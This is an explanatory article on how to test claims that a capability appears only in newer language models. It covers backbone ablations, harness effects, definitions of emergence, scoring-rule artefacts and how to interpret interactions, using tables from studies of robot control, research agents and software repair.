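# Testing whether an AI capability appears only in newer models

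## What does it mean to say that only newer models can do something?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Recent models also take in images, write and run code, and operate other software. Developers release new versions several times a year, and researchers often report that a new version can do something earlier ones could not. They usually check this by changing the model while keeping the task and the surrounding software the same. The results are hard to interpret because a new ability is only one of several things that can produce the same pattern of scores.

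Robot control is a recent example. For years, the common view was that a language model might plan a robot's work but could not control the robot directly, because it responded too slowly and reasoned poorly about space and physical causes. Isola (2026) wrote in *Robot-Use Agents* that these limits were "starting to melt away" with newer models such as Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra. A few weeks later, Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested older and newer models with the same control software in *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*. They used RoboDojo, a set of 42 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. The table shows success rates averaged over five groups of tasks.

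| Model | Developer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 (several sizes) | Alibaba | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Z.ai | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 8.06% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 19.17% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 21.39% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba | 25.00% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 37.50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 46.67% |

The claim that only newer models can control robots is true of the Qwen models, where the ability first appears in version 3.8. It is false of OpenAI's models, because GPT-5.6 already had some of this ability before the latest generation. GLM-5.3 Flash is recent but completes no tasks.

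### Backbone, harness, size and generation

The language model is only one part of the system that moves the robot. Researchers call it the backbone, and they can exchange it for another model. The software around the model is the harness, which many papers call a scaffold. It assembles the model's input, passes the model's commands to tools, stores its notes and keeps calling it until the task ends. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to an equation in which an agent is a language model plus a harness. The prompt is the text that the model receives, including the instructions and any worked examples.

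A backbone ablation is an experiment that changes only the backbone model. *Habitats* (2026), which describes a system for evolving the goals of simulated agents, includes a typical one. It tests three of Google's Gemini models in the same system, with the same prompts, settings and training budgets. All three reach near-perfect quality on one measure, and the newest produces more varied behaviour on another. *JustRUA* (2026) instead keeps GPT-6 fixed on the robot tasks and varies the harness piece by piece.

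A model's size and its generation are easy to confuse. Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, has 27 billion. A generation is one of a developer's successive releases, such as Qwen3.8 after Qwen3.7. A new generation may differ from the last in size, training data, training method or all of these. Elicitation is the effort researchers make, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training, to get a model to show what it can do.

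### Four claims in one sentence

People who report that only newer models can do something usually conflate four claims: that older models fail a particular test, that they lack the ability, that the ability appeared suddenly, and that nobody could have predicted it. Each claim needs different evidence, but evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

The easiest claim to establish is that older models fail a test. It requires their scores under a stated prompt, harness and budget, with enough attempts to make a score of zero informative. Yuan and colleagues gave most of the older models a single attempt at each of the 42 tasks. A model that succeeds on average once in thirty attempts would still score zero on such a run about a quarter of the time. However, several Qwen models all scored zero, which is harder to attribute to chance.

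To say that the older models lack the ability is a much stronger claim, because every test also makes demands that have little to do with the skill being tested. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next succeeded in 25% of attempts with the harness that Yuan and colleagues built, but in only 0.83% with RoboProbe, another team's harness. A researcher who had only RoboProbe would have concluded that the model was incapable. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Claude plays robotics*, when they connected language models to several robot bodies in several ways. The score depended as much on the body and the means of control as on the model. Keeping a legged robot upright by setting its joints directly would take about 83 commands a second, and current models manage fewer than one. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulation while the model worked out its next command, since many of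 their tests would otherwise have measured little except speed.

The evidence that a model lacks an ability is therefore that it still fails after people have tried hard to get it to succeed, preferably with a diagnosis of why. Yuan and colleagues provide a partial diagnosis. The earlier Qwen Flash and Plus models made errors in 47% to 82% of the geometric calculations they ran, often by reversing a change of coordinates, while GPT-5.6 Sol made errors in 0.7%. This is better evidence of a missing skill than the scores of zero, but it doesn't show whether an older model would succeed if a tool did the geometry for it.

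Showing that a capability appeared suddenly requires closely spaced measurements. OpenAI's Sol models went from 19% to 37.5% between versions 5.6 and 6.1. The Qwen Flash models went from zero to 25% between one release and the next, which could be a jump or a steep but gradual rise with no measurements in between. Whether progress looks sudden also depends on what is measured. In Berman and colleagues' tests of direct control of a robot arm, even the best model finished only 5.5% of tasks, so a graph of finished tasks stays near zero, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached, touched and grasped the target object far more often than Opus 4 did. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) attributes apparent jumps in general to the researcher's choice of scoring rule. Wei replies in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often want an exactly right result.

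Calling a capability unpredictable is justified only if someone tried to predict the newer models' performance from the older ones, by a reasonable method, and got it wrong. Surprise is weak evidence of unpredictability, because in most cases nobody had tried to make a prediction. Sudden changes can also be predictable. Water, for example, freezes abruptly at a known temperature.

### From larger models to newer ones

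*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) did much to establish the habit of bundling these claims. It called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". The paper plotted performance against scale, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used in training or the number of parameters. Performance on an emergent ability stays near random guessing until scale reaches some threshold, then climbs well above chance.

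Wei and colleagues give the example of arithmetic under few-shot prompting. The prompt shows the model a few solved problems before the new one, with no further training. The test covers addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers and multiplication of two-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² training operations. For Google's LaMDA, the rise came at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations. This fivefold difference on the same test suggests that the threshold depends on the model family as much as on the task, and Wei and colleagues warn against treating it as a fixed property of the ability.

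*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats figures showing that accuracy on three-digit addition alone rose from 1% at 6 billion parameters to 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The last step is a thirteenfold increase in size with no model in between. *Position* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2024), a critique of common claims about language models, objects that intermediate sizes would probably have shown a smooth transition.

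In their 2022 definition, Wei and colleagues also infer that because smaller models lack the ability, nobody could predict it by extrapolating from their performance. This is true of extending a flat line, but it doesn't rule out other methods of prediction. Rogers and Luccioni point out that the comparison between abilities people could forecast and those they could not is uneven. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from models with a thousandth of the compute, but its developers had chosen the target in advance and worked to make it predictable. Nobody had done so for the tasks on which Wei and colleagues found unpredictable gains.

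The definition concerned model size, and its clearest cases compare different sizes within one family, such as GPT-3. Many of those families used the same number of training examples at every size, so little besides size could explain an improvement. Even in 2022, size did not fully explain differences between families. PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance with 62 billion parameters on 14 tasks where LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggested that PaLM may have benefited from better data, with more code and more languages, and from design changes such as splitting numbers into digits. Testing each difference separately would have cost too much.

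Most claims today compare models that differ in several ways at once. From one generation to the next, developers change the training data and the post-training, which is the further training on instructions, human preferences and practice tasks that follows the initial training on text. They may also change the reasoning budget, which is how much working a model may write out before it answers. Size alone explains little in Yuan and colleagues' results, where Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters completed no robot task and Qwen3.8 with 27 billion completed some. They attribute the difference to training data, but comparing finished models cannot test that conjecture.

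The reasoning budget can also affect whether a capability appears only in newer models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that later generations solved a larger share of tasks on all six benchmarks it covers, and that on four of the six they also used less text for the tasks they solved. Giving every model the same budget may therefore cut off an older model that would have finished with a larger one.

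A newer model can also lose abilities that the older one had. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether a document answers a search query. With the same prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate overall than version 3.1, but it misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older model had judged correctly. Berman and colleagues found a similar pattern with a simulated four-legged robot. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn, but it scored only 3% at getting round walls it could not see, compared with 15% for Opus 4.6.

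### What "emergent" means

Reports of new abilities often call them emergent, a term with at least three meanings besides the one in Wei and colleagues' definition. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes muddled discussion among journalists, researchers and members of Congress to confusion over the term.

The oldest meaning of "emergent" comes from the study of complex systems. Fluid dynamics describes water through bulk quantities such as pressure, without following single molecules. This simpler description predicts what the water will do, and properties at that level are called emergent. Krakauer and colleagues want the same standard for language models. To call an ability emergent, a researcher would need to find a simpler organisation inside the network that explains the behaviour without tracking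 every parameter. A jump in test scores is neither required nor enough. A half-written program can also start working suddenly when someone adds the last missing part, but this is not considered emergence. Their candidates for emergence include a small network that learned from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board, though they note doubts about how compact that representation is and whether the network relies on it. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) adopts this standard and concludes that most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue remain untested against it.

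Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, uses a less demanding standard for emergence and argues that language models' abilities are genuinely emergent even though nobody can yet identify the patterns inside the network that produce them. Neural networks are nonlinear and extremely sensitive. Changing a single starting value by one part in ten billion can alter the trained network as much as starting afresh. Havlík argues that a network's abilities belong to the whole and cannot be worked out from its neurons. That may be right, but it is as true of old networks as of new ones, and Rogers and Luccioni make a similar point about a simple network that sorts reviews into positive and negative. Emergence in this sense therefore cannot distinguish what only newer models can do.

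Others call an ability emergent when the model had no training for it. Rogers and Luccioni find this definition ambiguous. It could mean that the developers did not know the training data contained relevant material, in which case training a language model is "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". Or it could mean that the data contained no such material. Proving this requires searching the training data, which many developers keep secret, and Rogers and Luccioni knew of no adequate method even for models with public data. They concluded that there was no evidence for emergence in this second, stricter sense.

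Current papers often use "emerge" even more loosely. Yuan and colleagues write that robot control emerges from a combination of general skills, meaning roughly that it rests on them. Elsewhere they write that it did not emerge uniformly with the latest generation, meaning that it did not appear uniformly. For a claim about newer models, the bare 2022 definition is the most useful, with "older" and "newer" replacing "smaller" and "larger". Suddenness and unpredictability then have to be shown separately.

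### Why the answer matters

Developers base decisions on such claims. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of that model, OpenAI describes a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws, and says this calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic had earlier limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the same kind of ability. If abilities grow steadily and forecasts of them prove accurate, a developer can prepare safeguards before a model exists. Otherwise, it has to test every new model for abilities the last one lacked.

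Restricting a model also does the most good when older and freely available models lack the ability. If they failed only because they didn't have a good harness, the ability is already available without the restricted model. In the RoboProbe results, only a proprietary model seemed able to control robots. GPT-6 Astra scored 22.48%, against 0.83% for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose parameters anyone can download. With the harness from Yuan and colleagues, the Qwen model scored 25%, higher than Astra's earlier score, at a cost of about one dollar per attempt. Astra also improved with the new harness, to 46.67%, so a real difference between the models remained, but it was now one of degree.

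## How is a backbone ablation designed and read?

Successive models usually differ in several ways at once, so a change in score after swapping the backbone has many possible causes. A good design rules out as many of them as possible before the test starts, beginning with the choice of models.

### Choosing the models

A size series compares models of several sizes from one generation, such as the small and large versions of Qwen3.5. Models released together usually share most of their training data, their post-training and their format for calling tools. A difference between them is therefore more likely to come from size, although developers often train the small models to imitate the large ones and sometimes build them differently.

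A generation series consists of successive releases from one developer in the same price range, such as Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5 and 4.6. This removes differences between companies, including their conventions for tools and output. The models still differ in everything the developer changed between releases, often including size, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish for their main models. The newer model was also trained on more recent text, which may include the test.

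To show that being newer matters, a researcher needs both series. The clearest result is a small new model that succeeds where a large old one fails, as happened with the Qwen models in Yuan and colleagues' robot tests. *YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) includes a small version of this design. It presents a system that carries out a machine-learning project and writes the paper. Four language models graded the system's papers on ten topics from 1 to 10. The average grade was 4.20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the backbone, 4.45 with Opus 4.5, which is from a more expensive tier of the same generation, and 5.05 with Sonnet 4.6. Moving to the next generation raised the average more than moving to the next tier, but grades varied so much between topics that neither difference is reliable.

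Large differences between models can be hard to see from their names. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, tested Munin, a system that answers scientists' questions from their own collection of papers. Two of the backbones they used were Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.8-27B. The newer model has slightly fewer parameters in total, but it uses all 27 billion at a time, while the older one uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion.

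Two model generations are too few to show a trend. *GhostShell* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had language models control a small four-legged robot by writing nested commands, and scored the commands from 0 to 1 against a reference answer. On 30 tasks with five attempts each, Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.77, Sonnet 4 scored 0.83 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.73. A researcher who tested only two consecutive versions would have reported either progress from 3.7 to 4 or a decline from 4 to 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.73, 0.74 and 0.74. In one task, the robot had to keep nodding until it had taken three steps backward. Sonnet 4 scored 0.80 on it and Sonnet 4.5 scored zero, so the evidence from that task would support a claim that only the older of these two models has the ability.

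These results refute the assumption that a newer model will do at least as well as its predecessor. They are weaker evidence of what the newest models can do. Gong and colleagues left out reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, because they are too slow for a live robot. The reference answers may also be too narrow. When the instruction was to nod and then wave, 14 of the 21 models scored exactly 0.35. Gong and colleagues think these models failed to produce the expected command for waving, but so many identical scores could also mean that the instructions led the models to a different command.

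### Keeping everything else the same

The researcher then holds constant the prompts, tools, scoring, token budget (a token is a word or part of a word) and sampling settings, which control how much chance enters the output. *LAGO* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that published scores for a single model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, range from 25% to 62%, depending on the harness and how much text it lets the model see. Many differences between generations are smaller than that, which is a good reason to keep the setup the same.

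Fischer and colleagues gave every model the same 199 multiple-choice questions about biology papers, one at a time, with up to 16,384 tokens of output and 900 seconds per question. They served both Qwen models with the same limit on input length, so that switching models would not also change how much text the model could take as input. However, the runs without the harness used a sampling temperature of 0.7, while the runs with it used the harness's own settings, and some of the harness's effect may come from that difference.

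A harness can put one model at a disadvantage even when every model runs with the same settings. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at first scored 46.7% in Munin. Fischer and colleagues then found that their serving software was corrupting about 3% of tool names and that their scoring program did not recognise answers in bold type, which gpt-oss used. After they fixed both faults, its score rose to 56.3%, while the Qwen models' results did not change. They had developed the harness with Qwen models, so they would have noticed faults that affected Qwen earlier. A researcher who builds a harness around the newest model can put an older one at the same disadvantage.

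Breaking down the failures helps catch such problems. In another condition, Fischer and colleagues pasted five documents into the prompt and asked for an answer in one go. The score of gpt-oss fell to 10.1%, which could be mistaken for incompetence, but the model had ended its turn without writing an answer on 162 of the 199 questions. When it did answer, it was right 80% of the time.

*Habitats*, the system for evolving the goals of simulated agents, has a different problem, because its measure of diversity changes with the model. The backbone writes the goals, and the system measures the agents' diversity by how differently they perform on those goals. After 30 rounds of evolution, repeated three times for each model, diversity averaged 0.80 with Gemini 4 Argon, 0.49 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.38 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, but each figure is based on a different set of goals. The paper acknowledges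 this for its comparison of methods, and it applies equally to the comparison of models. The quality scores don't help distinguish the models either, because they are all close to the maximum.

### Versions, reruns and retired models

The same model name on a developer's service can refer to different models at different times. Wu and colleagues used DeepSeek under the name deepseek-reasoner, which does not specify a version. They recorded the dates of their runs, 17 February to 23 March 2026, and worked out from DeepSeek's change log that the name then referred to DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning switched on. Anyone who repeats the experiment under the same name may get a different model. Researchers should use dated version names where a developer offers them, and should always report the dates of their runs.

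Even a pinned model version does not give the same output every time, and Woo and colleagues point out that the commercial services they used do not uniformly guarantee that it will. The only remedy is to repeat runs, and the variation can be large. Gong and colleagues put their robot in front of a mirror beside another robot and asked the model which reflection was its own. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 each scored 8 out of 10 on the first attempt and 1 out of 10 on both repeats. With only one attempt, a researcher could have reported either that these models recognise themselves or that they can't, depending on which attempt it was.

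Fischer and colleagues measured the variation by running Qwen3.8 without the harness on two consecutive days. It scored 42.2% and 38.7%, so they treat differences of less than about 3.5 points as noise. Their main runs of the two Qwen models with the harness were also a day apart, and they had worked on the harness in between. They therefore ran both models again on the same day and found no difference, with a margin of 4 points either way.

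Developers eventually withdraw old models from their services. People outside the company then can't repeat the tests on those models or try a better prompt, a larger budget or more attempts, so a claim that an old model lacks an ability stands because they can't test it further.

Saved outputs partly substitute for access to a retired model. Fischer and colleagues published their result for every question, so others can redo the statistics. Woo and colleagues published the papers that YouRA wrote and the judges' raw output, so others can grade the papers again. But saved outputs can't show how Sonnet 4.5 would have performed with a harness invented after its retirement. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem. Fischer and colleagues took Qwen3.6 out of everyday service on 25 August 2026 but kept a copy for testing, which let them compare it with its successor. A study that relies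 on commercial models should also include at least one older downloadable model, even if it is weaker.

### The run without the method

Researchers often claim that a method, such as a new harness, works only with newer models. To test this, they need four scores, because an older model and a newer one each have to do the tasks with and without the method.

| | Without the method | With the method |
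|---|---|---|
| Older model | A = 10% | B = 20% |
| Newer model | C = 40% | D = 60% |

The method's gain is B − A for the older model and D − C for the newer one. The interaction is the difference between the two gains:

(D − C) − (B − A) = (60 − 40) − (20 − 10) = 10 percentage points

Many papers report only the right-hand column. *Habitats* attributes the greater diversity with Gemini 4 Argon to the system's ability to use a stronger model, but without a baseline for each model, we cannot tell whether Gemini 4 Argon would write more varied goals in any system. Gong and colleagues did replace their command format with ordinary function calling, and completed tasks fell from 15 of 15 to 6 of 15. They tested this only with GPT-4.1, so their results cannot show whether the format helps newer models more or less than older ones.

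The interaction between the four scores depends on the scale used to measure it. In the example above, the newer model gains twice as many percentage points as the older one. The odds, or the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, rise from 1:9 to 1:4 for the older model and from 2:3 to 3:2 for the newer one, a factor of 2.25 in both cases. Researchers often use the logarithm of the odds, which turns equal ratios into equal distances, and on that scale the interaction is exactly zero. If they instead divide the success rates, the older model benefits more, since its rate doubled while the newer model's rose by half.

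None of these scales is the only correct one. Percentage points suit a customer who wants to know how many more jobs will get done. Log-odds are closer to how educational testing often treats ability, with a person's skill and a question's difficulty adding up on that scale. An interaction in percentage points alone does not show that the newer model has a special aptitude for the method.

The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus made the general argument in *On interpretation of interactions* (1978). Psychologists measure how many items people recall and want to draw conclusions about memory itself, but they can safely assume only that better memory produces better recall. An interaction is removable if stretching or squeezing the scale, without changing the order of the scores, can make it disappear. A removable interaction supports no firm conclusion about memory. Wagenmakers and colleagues found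 in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (2012) that psychologists were still largely unaware of this more than thirty years later. Benchmark scores are related to a model's ability in the same way that recall is related to memory.

An interaction keeps its sign under any such rescaling if the method helps one model and harms the other, or if the model that was behind without the method is ahead with it. A quick check uses the fact that the interaction equals (A + D) − (B + C). If the higher of A and D is above the higher of B and C, and the lower of A and D is above the lower of B and C, the interaction is positive on every scale. If both comparisons go the other way, it is negative on every scale. In the example, A and D are 10 and 60, while B and C are 20 and 40. Both B and C lie between A and D, so the interaction can be positive, negative or zero, depending on the scale.

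The typical evidence for a capability that only newer models have is a borderline case. Suppose both models score 0% without the harness, and with it the older model still scores 0% while the newer one reaches 25%. No rescaling of these four scores can remove the interaction. But scores cannot fall below 0%, so the harness may have brought the older model close to succeeding without raising its score. Wagenmakers and colleagues therefore put patterns in which two scores are equal in a separate class, on the boundary between removable and non-removable interactions.

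### Three ablations with all or most of the scores

Fischer and colleagues ran each of their three models with and without the harness. The last column gives the factor by which the harness multiplied the odds of a right answer, calculated from their scores.

| Model | Without harness | With harness | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33.7% | 86.9% | 53.3 | 13 |
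| Qwen3.8-27B | 38.7% | 87.4% | 48.7 | 11 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.7% | 56.3% | 15.6 | 1.9 |

The harness raised the score of the older model, Qwen3.6, by 4.6 points more than that of Qwen3.8, a difference too small to interpret. The difference would have been 8.1 points if Fischer and colleagues had used their other run of Qwen3.8 without the harness, which scored 42.2%. The comparison does show that using this harness well is not a new ability of Qwen3.8, because Qwen3.6 does it just as well.

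The contrast with gpt-oss is far more robust. Without the harness, gpt-oss scored 2 points higher than Qwen3.8, which is within the noise. With it, gpt-oss scored 31 points lower, at 56% against 87%. The interaction is certain to survive rescaling only if gpt-oss is really no worse than Qwen3.8 without the harness. But even if it were a point worse, removing the interaction would take a scale nobody would choose, on which that one point counted as much as the distance from 56% to 87%.

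These models do differ in how much they gain from the harness, but Fischer and colleagues rightly refuse to name a cause. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 and both Qwen models are newer, but gpt-oss also differs from them in developer, architecture, numerical precision and sampling settings. Its behaviour gives some clues. It searched the web on only 17 of the 199 questions, whereas each Qwen model made more than 300 searches. With the harness it became more cautious but only slightly more knowledgeable, declining to answer about a third of the questions and getting 90% of its attempts right. An older Qwen model of similar size would be a better test of whether the model's age matters.

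Woo and colleagues removed four components of YouRA one at a time and measured how far the average grade fell. They found smaller gains with the newer model.

| Component removed | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent record of hypotheses and evidence | 1.32 | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| Separate model that controls the workflow | 1.82 | 1.20 | 0.35 |
| External tools | 1.38 | 1.40 | 0.63 |
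| Redesign or restart after failures | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

Every removal lowered the grade least with Sonnet 4.6. Woo and colleagues conclude that a stronger model partly makes up for a missing component, which is plausible, but they tested only whether each removal lowered the grade across all three models, not whether the drops differed between models. The interactions between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 are also all removable, meaning that rescaling the grades without changing their order could eliminate them. For example, adding the separate controller raised the grade from 2.38 to 4.20 with Sonnet 4.5 and from 4.70 to 5.05 with Sonnet 4.6. Nobody knows whether a point near the bottom of a judge's ten-point scale represents as much improvement as a point in the middle.

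The choice of harness strongly affected the apparent gap between generations. Sonnet 4.6 was 0.85 points ahead of Sonnet 4.5 with the complete system and 2.32 points ahead without the separate controller. The controller was a language model, GPT-5.2, which Woo and colleagues kept the same in every configuration that included it. That isolates the effect of changing Claude, but it also means that a capable outside model made some of the decisions for the weaker backbones. None of these results shows a new ability, since every model produced papers of some merit in every configuration.

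Wu and colleagues dealt with this kind of arrangement by swapping the models separately. In their system, LAGO, a planner divides a job into parts for executors to carry out. The team tried different models in each role on 50 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. One of the planners was a version of Qwen3-30B further trained on records of successful plans.

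| Planner | Qwen3-30B as executor | DeepSeek-V3.2 as executor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 4% | 34% |
| Qwen3-30B with further training | 6% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | not run | 50% |

Replacing Qwen with DeepSeek helped more in the executor role, where it added 30 points or more, than in the planner role, where it added 16. The planner still mattered. With the original Qwen3-30B planner and a DeepSeek executor, LAGO solved 34%, the same as a single DeepSeek agent working without LAGO, so the system beat the single agent only when it had a better planner.

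The planner's further training added 2 points with the weak executor and 6 with the strong one, an interaction of 4 points. The odds of solving a task, however, rose more with the weak executor (53%) than with the strong one (29%). These percentages come from very few tasks, as the weak executor went from two solved tasks to three and the strong one from 17 to 20. An interaction is also always less precise than the gains it compares, because it combines the errors of all four scores.

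Like the contrast between gpt-oss and Qwen, this comparison is between models from different developers, so it cannot show that anything is new. The design is still worth copying for claims about newer models because it can show which part of a job an older model fails at. The most important cell for this is the one Wu and colleagues left empty, which pairs a DeepSeek planner with Qwen3-30B. If Qwen3-30B had solved many more tasks with that planner, its 4% success rate would have been largely a failure of planning, which a better plan from any source could have fixed. If the rate had stayed near 4%, the weakness would lie in carrying out the repairs.

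## Can the way answers are scored make an ability seem sudden?

A scoring rule that gives credit only for a completely right answer can make steady progress look sudden. Successive models may improve at every part of a task but score near zero until they get nearly all the parts right, when their scores climb steeply. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this effect explains many reports of sudden abilities.

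### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose a task takes L steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake spoils the result. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is p multiplied by itself L times:

P(whole task right) = p^L

The table gives the results for a task of 50 steps.

| Chance of getting a step right | Average mistakes in 50 steps | Chance of getting all 50 right |
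|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95.1% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 80% to 90% halves the number of mistakes, but a test with 50 such tasks would most likely show zero successes at both levels. Raising it from 98% to 99% also halves the mistakes, and it increases the task success rate by 24 percentage points. A researcher who tests one model at 90% and its successor at 99%, and looks only at completed tasks, will report a new ability.

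Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo connect p to the size of the model. As a family of models grows, the loss on each token tends to fall smoothly. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. If it falls as a power of the number of parameters N, with constants c > 0 and α < 0, then:

- loss per token = (N/c)^α
- p = exp(−(N/c)^α)
- chance of getting L tokens right ≈ exp(−L × (N/c)^α)

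Accuracy depends on the loss multiplied by the length of the answer, so a model needs a proportionally lower loss to get longer answers right equally often. A model gets a one-token answer right half the time when its loss is 0.69, but for a 50-token answer the loss has to fall to 0.014. None of these expressions contains a jump, but on an ordinary graph of accuracy against the logarithm of model size, the curve for long answers stays flat for a long way and then climbs. The number of wrong tokens, which is about L × (1 − p), falls gradually as the model grows.

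Multiple-choice questions can produce a similar effect in a single step. A model usually gets a point if it puts more probability on the right option than on any other. With two options, raising the probability of the right one from 49% to 51% changes the score for that question from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that a benchmark measures how often some continuous score exceeds a threshold, so accuracy can rise steeply while the underlying score rises slowly. But benchmark accuracy is an average over many questions, so it jumps only if many of them cross the threshold at about the same model size.

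### When the steps are not independent

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that success at one step does not change the chance of success at the next, and that the model cannot repair its mistakes. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge in a footnote that the steps are not independent, but note that the approximation still produces curves like the published ones. The size of the error depends on how the assumptions fail.

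If some tasks are harder than others, the formula can greatly underestimate the success rate. For example, a model might get 99% of the steps right on half of the tasks and 81% on the other half. Its average is 90%, for which the formula gives a success rate of 0.5%. The model would actually complete about 30% of the tasks, nearly all of them from the easier half.

If a model becomes less reliable as it goes along, the formula overestimates its chance of success. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. They then named one word per turn and asked for the running total, so the models needed no plan or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than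 half of its runs. If its accuracy had been the same on every turn, it would have been about 95.5% or less, which is clearly worse than its accuracy on the first turn.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain more or fewer errors. The more errors these answers contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason in writing before they answer did not. If a newer model completes long tasks because its earlier mistakes no longer lead it to make more, its behaviour really has changed, even though a test of single steps would barely show it.

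Agents can do worse or better than the formula predicts. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, for which the formula gives 33.0%. The paper suggests that agents tend to persist in their mistakes. If one mistake is enough to fail a task, that can't be the full explanation, because the model must also have done worse on later parts of the task than on the first. On average, the ten models in the study did better than the formula predicts. They completed 76.3% of short tasks and 50.5% of long ones, whereas applying the formula to the short-task average gives 34%.

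The same formula underlies a well-known account of how agents' success falls with the length of a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a roughly constant rate per minute of the time a human would need for the task. If so, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate declines during a task. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual graph of success against task length cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve as a declining rate. Running each task several times helps because it shows how much success depends on the task. Zhao's estimates for five leading models, based on one data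 release from the evaluation organisation METR, contradict a constant or declining failure rate, but only under assumptions that cannot be tested with that data.

### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo first tested their explanation on arithmetic by GPT-3 and its instruction-following version, InstructGPT. Four models were available, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. After seeing two solved examples, the models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers or added pairs of four-digit numbers. When the researchers scored the outputs by accuracy, the ability appeared suddenly for answers with four or five digits. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. On that measure, performance improved smoothly with model size.

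They also generated more test problems, because a test with 100 problems cannot measure a success rate of 0.1%. With the larger test, every model scored above chance even on strict accuracy. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

Berti and colleagues object that edit distance counts 2724 as only one token away from the correct answer to 4237 + 5487, although it is wrong by 7,000. This is a fair criticism of edit distance as a measure of arithmetic, but a model that gets the last three digits right is unlikely to be guessing, so the measure does record some progress. Their more serious objection is that the graph showing smooth improvement in accuracy has a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% looks no bigger than one from 0.1% to 1%. On some of the tasks, accuracy still went from below 10% to nearly 100% at the last increase in size.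 The two largest models differ 26-fold in size, so the data cannot show how steep the rise was between those sizes.

The second test used BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. If sudden abilities belonged to the models, they should appear under every reasonable scoring rule. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found possible sudden abilities under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred rules. Two rules accounted for more than 92% of the cases in a separate list that Wei had compiled by hand. One was the multiple-choice rule, and the other gave credit only if the output exactly matched the expected text. For the LaMDA models, whose outputs were public, replacing the multiple-choice rule with a continuous one, the Brier score, made the jumps disappear.

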